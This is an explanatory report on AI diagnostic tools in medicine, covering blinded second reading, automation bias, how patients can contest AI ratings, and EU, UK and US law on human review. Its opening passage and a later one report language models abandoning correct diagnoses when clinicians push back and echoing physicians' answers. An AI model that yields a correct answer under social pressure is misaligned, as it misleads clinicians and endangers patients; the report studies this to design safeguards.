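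Arguing with the model afterwards is a poor substitute for asking it first. GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for it, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The GPT-5 variants that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis just 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a correction in only slightly more than a quarter of cases.

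### Who should answer first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's answer first with physicians who wrote down their own answers first. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. Those who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case.

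In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the physician and 3% of the time when it answered before. The sample covered only two of the six patients, and another AI model judged which diagnoses matched. But both groups had the same patients, so differences in case difficulty can't explain a gap that large.

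However, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall, compared with 82% for those who answered first and then saw the AI's answer, and 75% for those without AI. The difference between the first two groups could be chance. But the group that saw the AI's answer first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference is less likely to be chance.

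Another result counts against making doctors answer first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of doctors working with AI, which found that doctors who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than systems where either the doctor or the AI handed over to the other.

Both findings concern the accuracy of the final answer, which will often improve when doctors defer to an AI system that is usually right. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as either group of physicians. A hospital that wants the best single answer might reasonably show doctors the AI's output early. But Ruth wants a second reader to notice when the AI is wrong, and that is harder for a doctor who starts from the AI's answer.

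A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by hiding the doctor's and the model's answers until both are finished. The model in Everett and colleagues' trial copied physicians because the physicians pasted their answers in with the case. Hospital software could send the model only the case while the doctor works on it, then show the two answers side by side.

### A procedure for blinded review

Taken together, the trials support a procedure like this one:

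1. The reviewer receives the raw data, such as the scan, earlier scans, test results and symptoms, without the first diagnosis or rating.
2. The reviewer records a diagnosis, a next step and a level of confidence, and the system locks the entry.
3. The system reveals the first answer. The reviewer can add a revised opinion and a reason for it, but can't erase the original.
4. If the two original answers differ in a way that would change the patient's care, the case goes to a third reader, who also records a view before seeing the other two.

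If the reviewer is an AI system, the same rules apply. It should get the case in a new session, without the doctor's diagnosis anywhere in the text.

The software used in English breast screening can already hide the first reader's opinion from the second. When a centre switches on blinding, the second reader sees only the word "Entered" in its place. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded reading in the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader had called a woman back for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if that decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. At many centres, agreement meant that no third reader looked at the scan.

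That effect is modest, and blinding didn't clearly increase the number of cancers found. Centres also chose whether to blind, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme without third readers in which blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%, but blinding also led to more biopsies that found nothing malignant.

The rule in step 4 about *original* answers matters because recording a judgment doesn't stop a doctor from abandoning it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians each answer 16 skin disease questions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

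Sources made wrong advice more persuasive. When the physician was right and the AI wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. A third reader who saw only the disagreements that remained after the AI's answer was revealed would have missed the cases in which physicians gave up a right answer. Sending the third reader every original disagreement also means reviewing many sensible changes of mind, so a hospital might do this only for decisions such as a biopsy, surgery or stopping treatment.

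The third reader can be wrong too. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second human reader with a Google system on past mammograms from about 45,600 women, and pairs of specialists settled the disagreements. The specialists overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or received a diagnosis by the next screening round, including 13 whose cancer the original screening had found. But the AI was sometimes right for the wrong reason, since it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location the researchers knew.

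Overruling the AI also spared many healthy women unnecessary tests. The first reader and the AI together had correctly cleared 88.2% of women without cancer, and the specialists' review raised this to 96.8%. The alternative to a third reader is to recall every woman flagged by either reader, but that leads to more unnecessary tests. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the second reader of 99,013 mammograms found 82 more cancers by recalling 612 more women, so 530 had further tests without a cancer diagnosis.

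### Costs in time and lost context

Hiding the first answer takes little extra time in itself. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer spent about a minute longer on each case, a difference that chance could explain. The difference grew to a minute and a half when the researchers left out participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

Third readings add to specialists' workload. In Warren and colleagues' study, one centre sent only disagreements to specialists, and using the AI there raised the number of these reviews from 891 to 2,158. The researchers still estimated a 36% saving in reading time at that centre, because the AI had replaced a human reader on most scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar trade-off, with 32% less reading time overall but 60% more third readings.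 Ruth's hospital wouldn't make a similar saving, because a chest CT usually has only one reader. In her case, a second and perhaps a third reading would be extra work.

If software detects a possible brain bleed, the doctor should see the alert at once because the patient can't wait for an independent reading, which can follow when the patient is safe. For less urgent scans, software can move a patient up the queue without displaying its finding. A reviewer may still infer something about the finding from the patient's place in the queue, or from the assignment of a second reader in a programme like the Swedish one, where only high-scoring scans get two readers.

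Withholding too much would make the second opinion worse. In Warren's study, specialists said that earlier images changed their decision in 60% of the disputed AI cases where such images were available. It is therefore useful to separate facts from conclusions. The second radiologist needs Ruth's age, cough, smoking history and earlier scans, but the conclusion "probable cancer" can wait until step 3.

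The facts passed to the second reviewer can still reflect the first doctor's opinion, because the first doctor chose which ones to collect. A doctor who suspected cancer will have asked about weight loss, but perhaps not about a childhood infection that could have left a scar. The second reviewer should therefore be able to ask Ruth more questions before recording a view. Mentioning the nodule also reveals that somebody found one, but that is acceptable here because Ruth wants to know what it is, not whether a second radiologist would notice it.

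Most of the pathologists in Elmore's trial preferred to have the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion. The procedure still shows it to them, but only after they have committed to their own. Seeing it then can also help the patient, because the first reader may have noticed something the second missed. Blinding also has a drawback, since a doctor who has committed to an answer may defend it even when the AI is right. That is another reason to send disagreements to a third reader automatically rather than let the doctor decide whether she needs one.

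### Checking that reviewers aren't merely agreeing

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that hospitals can't assume people will review AI output effectively and consistently. A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show that they do, since two good readers will agree on most easy cases. The locked entries in step 2 give hospitals better evidence.

Chanda and colleagues used two rates that a hospital could copy:

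- when the doctor was wrong and the AI right, how often the doctor switched to the AI's answer (64.3% in their study)
- when the doctor was right and the AI wrong, how often the doctor kept her own answer (64.6%)

A reviewer who merely agrees would score close to 100% on the first rate and close to zero on the second. Calculating either rate requires knowing the correct diagnosis, as does the paired-error audit. The second also requires many cases, because it counts only those where the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. Only 48 of the study's 736 answers met that condition, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 51% and 78%.

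A hospital can also check for steering without knowing which answers were right. It hides the first answer in a random sample of cases, shows it in the rest, and compares how often reviewers agree with it. If they agree much more often when they can see it, the first answer is steering them. To reliably detect a gap as small as the one in English breast screening (69.8% against 74.7%), the hospital would need about 1,300 scans flagged by the first reader in each group. A few dozen would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Dratsch and colleagues found.

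Blinding also has to work in practice. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. There may be good reasons to see the first answer early, but the system should record each time this happens, and those cases shouldn't count as independent readings.

The reasons reviewers give for revising an answer also help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, which is the purpose of a second reader. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. If reviewers at a hospital often give this second reason, they are becoming more confident without looking again.

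Not every study finds that doctors copy the AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier did little better than guessing at telling which notes came from doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment. This suggests the doctors weren't copying it wholesale, and a hospital could run the same test on its own notes. The test wouldn't catch a doctor who adopts the AI's diagnosis but explains it in her own words, or show whether doctors ignored good advice.

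Hospitals can test for that with old cases whose outcome they know. They can give reviewers a practice session in which some of the AI's answers are wrong, as Qazi and colleagues did, and see who notices. The errors should be the kind the product makes, and rare enough that reviewers don't start distrusting everything. They should never appear in a current patient's record, where another doctor might act on one before anyone removes it.

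## What a patient needs in order to contest an AI decision

Suppose another radiologist reads Ruth's scan without seeing the software's rating and thinks the nodule is an old scar. This second opinion gives Ruth good evidence, but the words "probable cancer" are still in her record. To have them corrected, she has to persuade the hospital that the rating is wrong.

### Contesting a decision or adapting to it

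A patient who gets an unwelcome decision may want to have it changed, or to change something about himself to get a different result next time. Computer scientists call the second option *recourse*. For example, a surgeon might postpone a man's knee replacement because software predicts that, at 130 kilograms, he will recover badly. If the prediction is sound, the man needs to know how much weight to lose.

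But perhaps he weighs 103 kilograms and a clerk swapped two digits, recording 130. Then he needs to see the entry and have it corrected. If he followed advice about recourse instead, he would try to lose 27 kilograms because of a clerical error.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have studied recourse far more than contestability. This is a particular problem in medicine, where recourse is often impossible. Ruth can't change the size of her nodule or her age. Recourse also assumes that the decision was right, so it leaves the patient responsible for changing the outcome even when the hospital made the mistake.

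### What a hospital would have to tell the patient

A right to say "I disagree" is worth little to a patient who doesn't know what she is disagreeing with. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, list 13 pieces of information that a patient should be able to get, under four headings:

| Subject | What the patient could find out | Example for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
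| Her data | Which kinds of data the system used, and where they came from | Whether it used her smoking history, and from which record |
| Possible bias | What data the developer trained it on, who labelled them, and which biases anyone tested for | Whether the training scans included people with scars from old infections |
| Performance | How accurate it is, how anyone measured that, the main findings behind the result, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would prompt a reconsideration | How likely a scar is, and whether an unchanged repeat scan would alter the rating |
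| Division of labour | What the AI did, what staff did, and who is responsible | Whether her doctor read the scan before seeing the rating |

Most patients will never ask for all this information, and Ploug and Holm don't want doctors to recite it. Doctors must always disclose that an AI system gave advice, but they can wait for the patient to ask for the rest. Developers and hospitals must have it ready, and hospitals must train staff to explain it and to help patients judge whether they have grounds to contest the decision. Nobody has to trace the software's internal calculations, so the duty wouldn't force hospitals to use simpler, less accurate systems. Ploug and Holm would hold doctors to a comparable list, but they leave others to write that list.

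Ruth can use the list to see where to look for a mistake, but it doesn't specify what she would have to find. Even if she learns that the software is right 92% of the time, she still doesn't know whether it is wrong in her case.

### Two ways for a rating to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a more exact account of what a mistake is. Their examples are loan applications and students accused of cheating, but the structure fits a diagnosis well. The software estimates a probability from the data it has about a person, and the decision depends on whether that estimate exceeds a threshold:

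estimated probability, given the recorded data > threshold

Suppose Ruth's software writes "probable cancer" whenever its estimate is above 50%, and its estimate for her is 56%. (These figures, like the others in Ruth's example, are invented.) The label can be wrong about Ruth, because the nodule is really a scar. It can also be wrong about what her data warrant. If only 400 of every 1,000 patients with her characteristics have cancer, the right estimate was 40%, and the software shouldn't have applied the label. One mistake can occur without the other:

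| | The nodule is cancer | The nodule is a scar |
|---|---|---|
| 56% is right for patients like her | Label correct | Wrong about Ruth, though her data supported it |
| 40% is right for patients like her | Correct about Ruth, by luck | Wrong about Ruth and about her data |

If the 56% figure is right, 440 of every 1,000 patients like Ruth will get the label without having cancer. A hospital that sets the threshold at 50% has accepted those mistakes in advance. So to get the label removed, Ruth needs evidence that it is wrong in her case, not just that it is often wrong.

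Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately don't challenge the threshold. They want the person to win by the decision-maker's own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and an institution can't easily dismiss an argument built on its own rules. This is shrewd, but it leaves out an objection Ruth may care about more, that the threshold is wrong for someone who fears a collapsed lung.

### Why explanations rarely settle the matter

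Many developers supply explanations with their software because they think people can use them to catch errors. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three common explanation methods and proved that, even when a person understands the subject correctly, a conflict between her understanding and an explanation shows only that the software makes an error somewhere near her case.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have altered the result. Ruth might learn that the software wouldn't have applied the label if her nodule had measured eight millimetres instead of nine. CT measurements can easily be off by a millimetre, so she could reasonably argue that nodules of both sizes should get the same result. If she is right, the software is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be that it didn't label the smaller one.

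Another method, LIME, estimates which features raise or lower the probability by making many small changes to a patient's data and fitting a simple formula to the results. Suppose it shows that a longer smoking history *lowers* Ruth's estimated risk. That is backwards, so if the formula fits the software closely enough, some of the software's estimates for similar patients must be wrong. But the errors may be too small to change the label, for example if the software gives 56% where the right answer is 60%.

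The third method, Anchors, looks for a short rule that nearly always predicts the software's answer. It might find that 95% of similar cases with a solid nodule over eight millimetres get the label. Doctors know that a fully calcified nodule is benign. So if more than 5% of those cases have fully calcified nodules, the software must be mislabelling some of them. This doesn't help Ruth if her nodule isn't calcified.

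Nearly all predictive software makes errors somewhere near most patients, so finding one is weak grounds for reversing a particular result.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, reach a similar conclusion from the patient's side. Most explanation methods describe how a system usually sorts patients, not why it gave one patient a particular result. A heat map marks the part of a scan that mattered most but doesn't show which feature of that part mattered. These methods also rarely explain why the system rejected another diagnosis, which is often what a surprised patient wants to know. The doctor then simplifies the explanation further so that the patient can understand it.

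They do describe one situation in which an explanation helps. A patient hears that a certain test result is important for the diagnosis, but she knows she never had the test. The explanation gives her a reason to check her data, even though it doesn't prove anything about the software.

### Three kinds of evidence that could overturn a rating

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal.

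One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its starting point. If the developer repeats the training with different choices, the new versions may be just as accurate overall and still disagree about individual patients. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of Ruth's software, of which 13 apply the label to her nodule and seven don't. Her data can warrant only one of those answers. If they warrant the label, seven versions are wrong, and if they don't, 13 are. So the share of versions that are wrong about her is at least:

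min(13, 7) ÷ 20 = 35%

This result is awkward for a hospital that has no reason to prefer one version over another. The minimum 35% chance of error applies to a version picked at random before anyone has seen its answer. Ruth's hospital used a version that sided with the majority, so the chance that her own label is wrong could be lower. The hospital could sensibly replace "probable cancer" with "uncertain", an option that a bank deciding on a loan doesn't have. Even if all 20 versions agreed, that wouldn't prove the label right, because they all learned from the same scans and could share an error.

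Wrong input data are easier to act on. Suppose the software also uses Ruth's smoking history, and her record says she smoked for 30 years when she smoked for three. Staff correct the entry and run the software again, and the estimate falls to 41%. The hospital would find it hard to keep the label, since it would have to argue that its own software can't be trusted. If the new estimate were 52%, the label would still stand even though Ruth was right about the entry. To find such errors, patients need to see the data the software used and to try a limited number of alternative values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

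The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the software never considered. Ruth remembers a chest scan from six years ago at another hospital, and it shows the same nodule at the same size. If the software doesn't look at old scans, 56% may be exactly right for the data it had. Suppose that 2% of cancers, but 60% of harmless nodules, would look unchanged after six years. The probability of cancer is then:

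(0.56 × 0.02) ÷ (0.56 × 0.02 + 0.44 × 0.60) = 0.04

So the old scan cuts the probability from 56% to about 4%. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions are as good as the available data allow, taking more evidence into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. They also acknowledge that software usually can't accept kinds of evidence it wasn't designed for. Ruth has to explain to a person why the old scan matters, and that person has to be willing to weigh it.

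This is the strongest of the three because it bears directly on whether she has cancer. It also requires no knowledge of AI, whereas only the developer could produce the 20 versions.

### Enough evidence for a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, mainly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, Ruth's point about the eight-millimetre nodule might get a person to look at her scan again, even though it couldn't remove the label by itself. The two papers are therefore compatible, and a hospital could use the lower standard to decide whether to review a decision and then the higher one to decide whether to overturn it.

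Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. If a patient learns that the software would have recommended a treatment had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she may not need to prove anything more. But many counterfactuals are true of any decision, so an institution that chooses which ones to disclose can choose harmless ones. Software could also give the same recommendation when only a patient's race or only her sex is changed, but a different one when both are changed together. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

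Huang and Grote would let people ask the model their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and some statistics. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. The presumed reason is that vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him.

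The example works less well than Huang and Grote intend. Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so Yaojun may have refuted the model's apparent reason but given his doctor a better reason for the same prediction. The example still shows why a review is the right response. A doctor who hears about the thalassaemia can order a blood test, whereas a clerk who just deleted the prediction might harm Yaojun.

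Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that no person takes part in the decision. Ruth's doctor did take part, so Ruth would also need to know how the doctor used the rating. Correcting the software's estimate won't change the advice if the doctor would have recommended a biopsy anyway.

### Building contestability into a hospital

A patient can bring excellent evidence and still get nowhere if the hospital has no way to receive it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research on this problem and drew out five features that a contestable system should have. In a hospital they would mean roughly this:

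| Feature | What the hospital would need |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A separate system that checks ratings and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control | A way for staff, and sometimes patients, to correct data, add context or override a rating |
| Explanations | A log of the software version, data and threshold behind each rating, and a justification of the result as well as a description of how it arose |
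| Human review on request | A clear, affordable route to a reviewer who can change the result and can look beyond the data the software used |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Documentation and up-to-date performance figures that patients' groups and researchers can examine |

The log is probably the best place to start, because it is cheap and the other features may fail without it. If the company updates the software between Ruth's scan and her complaint, nobody will be able to rerun the version that rated her nodule.

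Alfrink and colleagues also list six practices for the people who build and run a system: anticipating harms before development starts, involving the people affected in design choices, checking quality during development, checking it again after launch, planning to reduce risks, and accepting outside oversight. A hospital that buys finished software controls only some of these, so it would need to put the rest in its contract with the developer. Alfrink and colleagues offer the framework as a starting point for testing. It is a good checklist, but it isn't evidence that a hospital with all five features would correct more errors.

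Some researchers would also automate the review. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* proposes that systems explain themselves step by step and assess people's reasons for contesting a result. This could help a hospital sort complaints or ask a patient for a missing detail. Using it as the final stage of review would be risky because language models often give in to people who keep pushing, which would reward persistence over evidence.

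The law can also shape the procedure. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort contest procedures into four types along two lines. Lawmakers can fix the details in advance, such as deadlines and forms, or leave them open. They can also provide only a process, or add the grounds on which a person should win. Applied to Ruth's hospital, the four types might look like this:

| | Process only | Process and grounds |
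|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | The hospital must notify her of the rating, accept a complaint on a standard form and reply within 30 days | The same, and it must rerun the software if she shows that her data were wrong |
| Details left open | The hospital must let her contest the rating but designs the procedure itself | The hospital designs the procedure but must withdraw an inaccurate or discriminatory rating |

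Rules that list specific grounds for a challenge work well when the AI used wrong data, because the error is easy to define and rerunning the system may take minutes. When the AI overlooked a fact, patients need a more open right to contest the decision, since no legislator could list in advance every old scan or rare illness that might matter. But a right with no stated grounds is the easiest for a hospital to satisfy on paper, because the hospital can hear every complaint without upholding any.

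*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the organisation operating the AI should have to prove that the decision was fair and followed the relevant rules. That is reasonable for accuracy and bias, because the hospital or the developer has the evidence. But Ruth may be the only one who knows about the old scan, so she has to mention it. The hospital should then have to try to obtain it, since it is better placed to do so.

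### Two scores that patients couldn't readily challenge

A US opioid risk score shows why these details matter. American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and a product called NarxCare uses them to produce risk scores for doctors and pharmacists. In 2021 the magazine *WIRED* described a woman in Michigan, Kathryn, who was in hospital with severe pain from endometriosis when staff stopped giving her opioids. Her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient and cited NarxCare. Kathryn eventually found a likely cause. She had adopted sick dogs, and their prescriptions for opioids and sedatives were in the database under her name.

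The first two items on Ploug and Holm's list, the kinds of data used and where they came from, would have been enough for her to spot the wrong input data. She didn't need to know how the company weighted each prescription. A rerun without the dogs' medicines would have shown whether they had caused the high score.

The company has said that the scores should support a doctor's judgment, not replace it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned in its 2022 prescribing guideline that such scores hadn't been validated against outcomes such as overdose. Both statements may make doctors more careful, but neither gives a patient a way to see her score or have it recalculated.

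An individual challenge would have been much less effective against another American score, produced by a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital and reported in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill she was, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Ploug and Holm note that the study estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

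A Black patient whom the programme had passed over could have checked her data and found them correct. Equally good models would probably have given her a similar score, because they would also have predicted cost. Changing her race in a counterfactual would not have changed her score, because the algorithm didn't use race. She could have argued that the programme had overlooked her illnesses, but only if she knew that a score had kept her out. Even if she had succeeded, the programme would have used the same algorithm for the next patient.

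The researchers found the flaw by comparing thousands of people, and the developer then worked with them on a fix. A version that predicted both health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

Contesting a single decision can uncover systemic errors, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues, but somebody has to collect the complaints and look for a pattern. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. Hospitals would have to remove identifying details first. They should also test their systems on whole groups of patients without waiting for complaints.

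### Expertise, further tests and gaming

Patients do lack expertise for some purposes, which is the most common objection to all this. Nobody should expect Ruth to assess 20 versions of a model, but she is the best authority on how long she smoked, and Kathryn's evidence concerned her own dogs. The harder problem, which Huang and Grote describe, is that people don't know which facts about themselves matter. Ruth might never think to mention a scan she had years ago after a car accident, so somebody has to ask her.

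Case workers could do this, and many hospitals already employ people who help patients with complaints. These staff would need medical and technical support. Without such help, the patients who contest decisions will mostly be those with education, time and reasonable health. That is another reason for hospitals to check important data with every patient before acting on a rating. Doing so would catch some errors without anyone having to complain.

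Further tests often settle medical disputes better than argument does. Ruth will probably learn more about the nodule from her repeat scan than from a long correspondence with the hospital. The result that more evidence leads to fewer mistakes also supports testing, but it does not account for the risks of getting the evidence. A biopsy can collapse a lung, so it makes sense to correct a mistyped smoking history and find an old scan first.

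Tests also can't settle every dispute. No blood test could have shown that Kathryn wouldn't misuse opioids. The man waiting for a new knee can't prove he would have recovered well from an operation he never had. Sometimes the software has led someone to deny the patient the test itself.

The last objection is that patients who learn how a score works will game it. The risk depends on what they stand to gain. Ruth would gain nothing by tricking software into missing a cancer, and Ploug and Holm point out that decisions in health care are supposed to serve the patient, which makes the conflict of interest smaller than in lending. The conflict is larger when a score rations something scarce, such as an organ or a place in a nursing home. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people will usually be better at gaming. *The Right to Game AI-Systems* instead proposes gaming as a speculative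 right, a way of contesting AI. That is hard to accept for a transplant list, where a patient who moves up displaces someone else.

Withholding information from patients doesn't prevent people from gaming the system. In Germany's 2012 transplant scandal, doctors had falsified data to move their own patients up the liver waiting list. Checking the data works better than secrecy. A hospital can show a patient the information it used about her, keep the exact weights private, and ask for a record or a test before accepting any correction that would change the result.

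## Legal rights to human review and the record of insurance appeals

Ruth may find an old scan showing that her nodule hasn't changed in six years, but a hospital or insurer can ignore it unless the law requires someone to look at it. European law gives people a general right to human review of automated decisions, with limits that matter a great deal in medicine. American law mostly regulates insurers. Many of them must publish figures, so the United States has better evidence of what happens when patients appeal.

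### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision in three situations:

- it needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person
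- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests
- the person has explicitly consented

When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A fully automated decision can use health data only with the patient's explicit consent, or where a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, so a contract alone isn't enough.

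Some medical uses clearly fall under Article 22. Privacy-Web's *Mag AI beslissen over het lot van medische dossiers* concludes that the article applies when software selects old Dutch medical files for destruction or longer storage and no caregiver intervenes. Diagnosis is harder to classify because a doctor nearly always signs the result.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar problem in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender turned down a German applicant after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to challenge, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything. The court also treated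 Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled on what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in terms an ordinary person could follow, of which personal data had gone into the result and how the system had used them. A formula would not be enough, but a description of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

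Such an explanation would help Ruth if her record gave the wrong smoking history. It would help less if the record were correct, because showing what would have changed a rating seldom proves the rating wrong. Healthcare in Europe's *Do patients have a right to understand health AI?* suggests that patients need to know what the system recommends, how confident it is, and for which groups it performs poorly. Only the first two concern the patient's own result, and the ruling does not clearly entitle her to the third.

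### Reading Article 22 as a right to refuse

EU patients have no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions, so health law scholar Hannah van Kolfschooten proposes reading Article 22 as providing one in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*. She notes that critics have long considered Article 22 ineffective in practice, but that the *SCHUFA* ruling gave courts their first authoritative interpretation of it.

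The rules on health data support her proposal. If a hospital needs a patient's explicit consent before software alone decides about their care, the patient can refuse by withholding it. *SCHUFA* extends this protection to some decisions that a person formally makes. But a national law could authorise automated screening or triage on public-interest grounds without asking each patient.

Even on the most generous reading, Article 22 gives a patient who invokes it the right to have a person make the decision, but that person may still look at the AI's output.

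### When a doctor's signature takes a decision outside Article 22

If Ruth lived in Germany, her rights would depend on what her doctor did before signing:

| What happens | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The doctor studies the scan, considers the rating and advises a biopsy | No, because a person made the decision |
| The doctor signs the software's recommendation without opening the images | Probably, because the signature adds no judgment |
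| The software puts her scan at the back of the queue and nobody checks | Possibly, if the delay is long enough to affect her significantly |
| An insurer's program refuses to pay for the repeat scan | Yes, if no person considers the refusal |

The cases in the first two rows can produce identical paperwork. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the human review to be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. But Ruth would have to find out what her doctor did, and the doctor may sincerely believe that she made up her own mind. A locked record of the doctor's opinion, made before the rating appeared, would be good evidence for either side.

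*SCHUFA* could help Ruth even if her doctor did look at the scan, provided the doctor relied heavily on the rating. But in *SCHUFA*, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and the applicant couldn't overrule the lender. Ruth can decline the biopsy, so a court might conclude that the rating alone doesn't affect her significantly enough. She would have a better argument if the rating kept her from something she wanted, such as a place on a treatment list.

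### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strict rules for high-risk systems cover most diagnostic software, because it is a medical device that needs outside approval. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Hospitals must choose overseers with suitable training and authority, but these rules do not entitle Ruth to ask for a review.

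Article 86 does give individuals a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, which would avoid the argument over the doctor's signature, but it covers only systems listed in Annex III. These include systems for emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. Software that reads scans is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Ruth couldn't use Article 86 to question the rating. She could probably rely on it if a public insurer used AI to decide whether she qualified for the repeat scan.

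In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The start date for systems on the Annex III list would move from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. Article 14 is among the postponed rules. Article 86 is not, but it depends on a definition of high-risk systems that is being postponed, so a company could argue that the right has no effect yet.

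The European Commission has proposed two further changes. One would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed and make the contract exception easier to use, while keeping the special rule for health data. The other would move medical devices out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and leave most of the detail to device law. This might spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork but could delay the oversight rules further.

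### The UK's 2025 reform

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. For most personal data, organisations may now make significant automated decisions as long as they tell the person, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restriction largely remains for health data, so a hospital still needs explicit consent for such decisions, or a basis in law with a substantial public interest.

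The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". That is clearer than the European wording, and a doctor who signs without looking should not count as meaningfully involved. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could lower the standard. *SCHUFA* doesn't bind British courts, although they can take it into account.

### American laws on who may deny care

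No general American law entitles a patient to have a person review an AI system's diagnosis. States have concentrated on insurers instead. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health plans use AI to review requests for care but not to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data.

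Similar laws took effect elsewhere in 2026. Since January, Nebraska has barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for such a denial. Arizona's law is stricter. Since July, it has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment.

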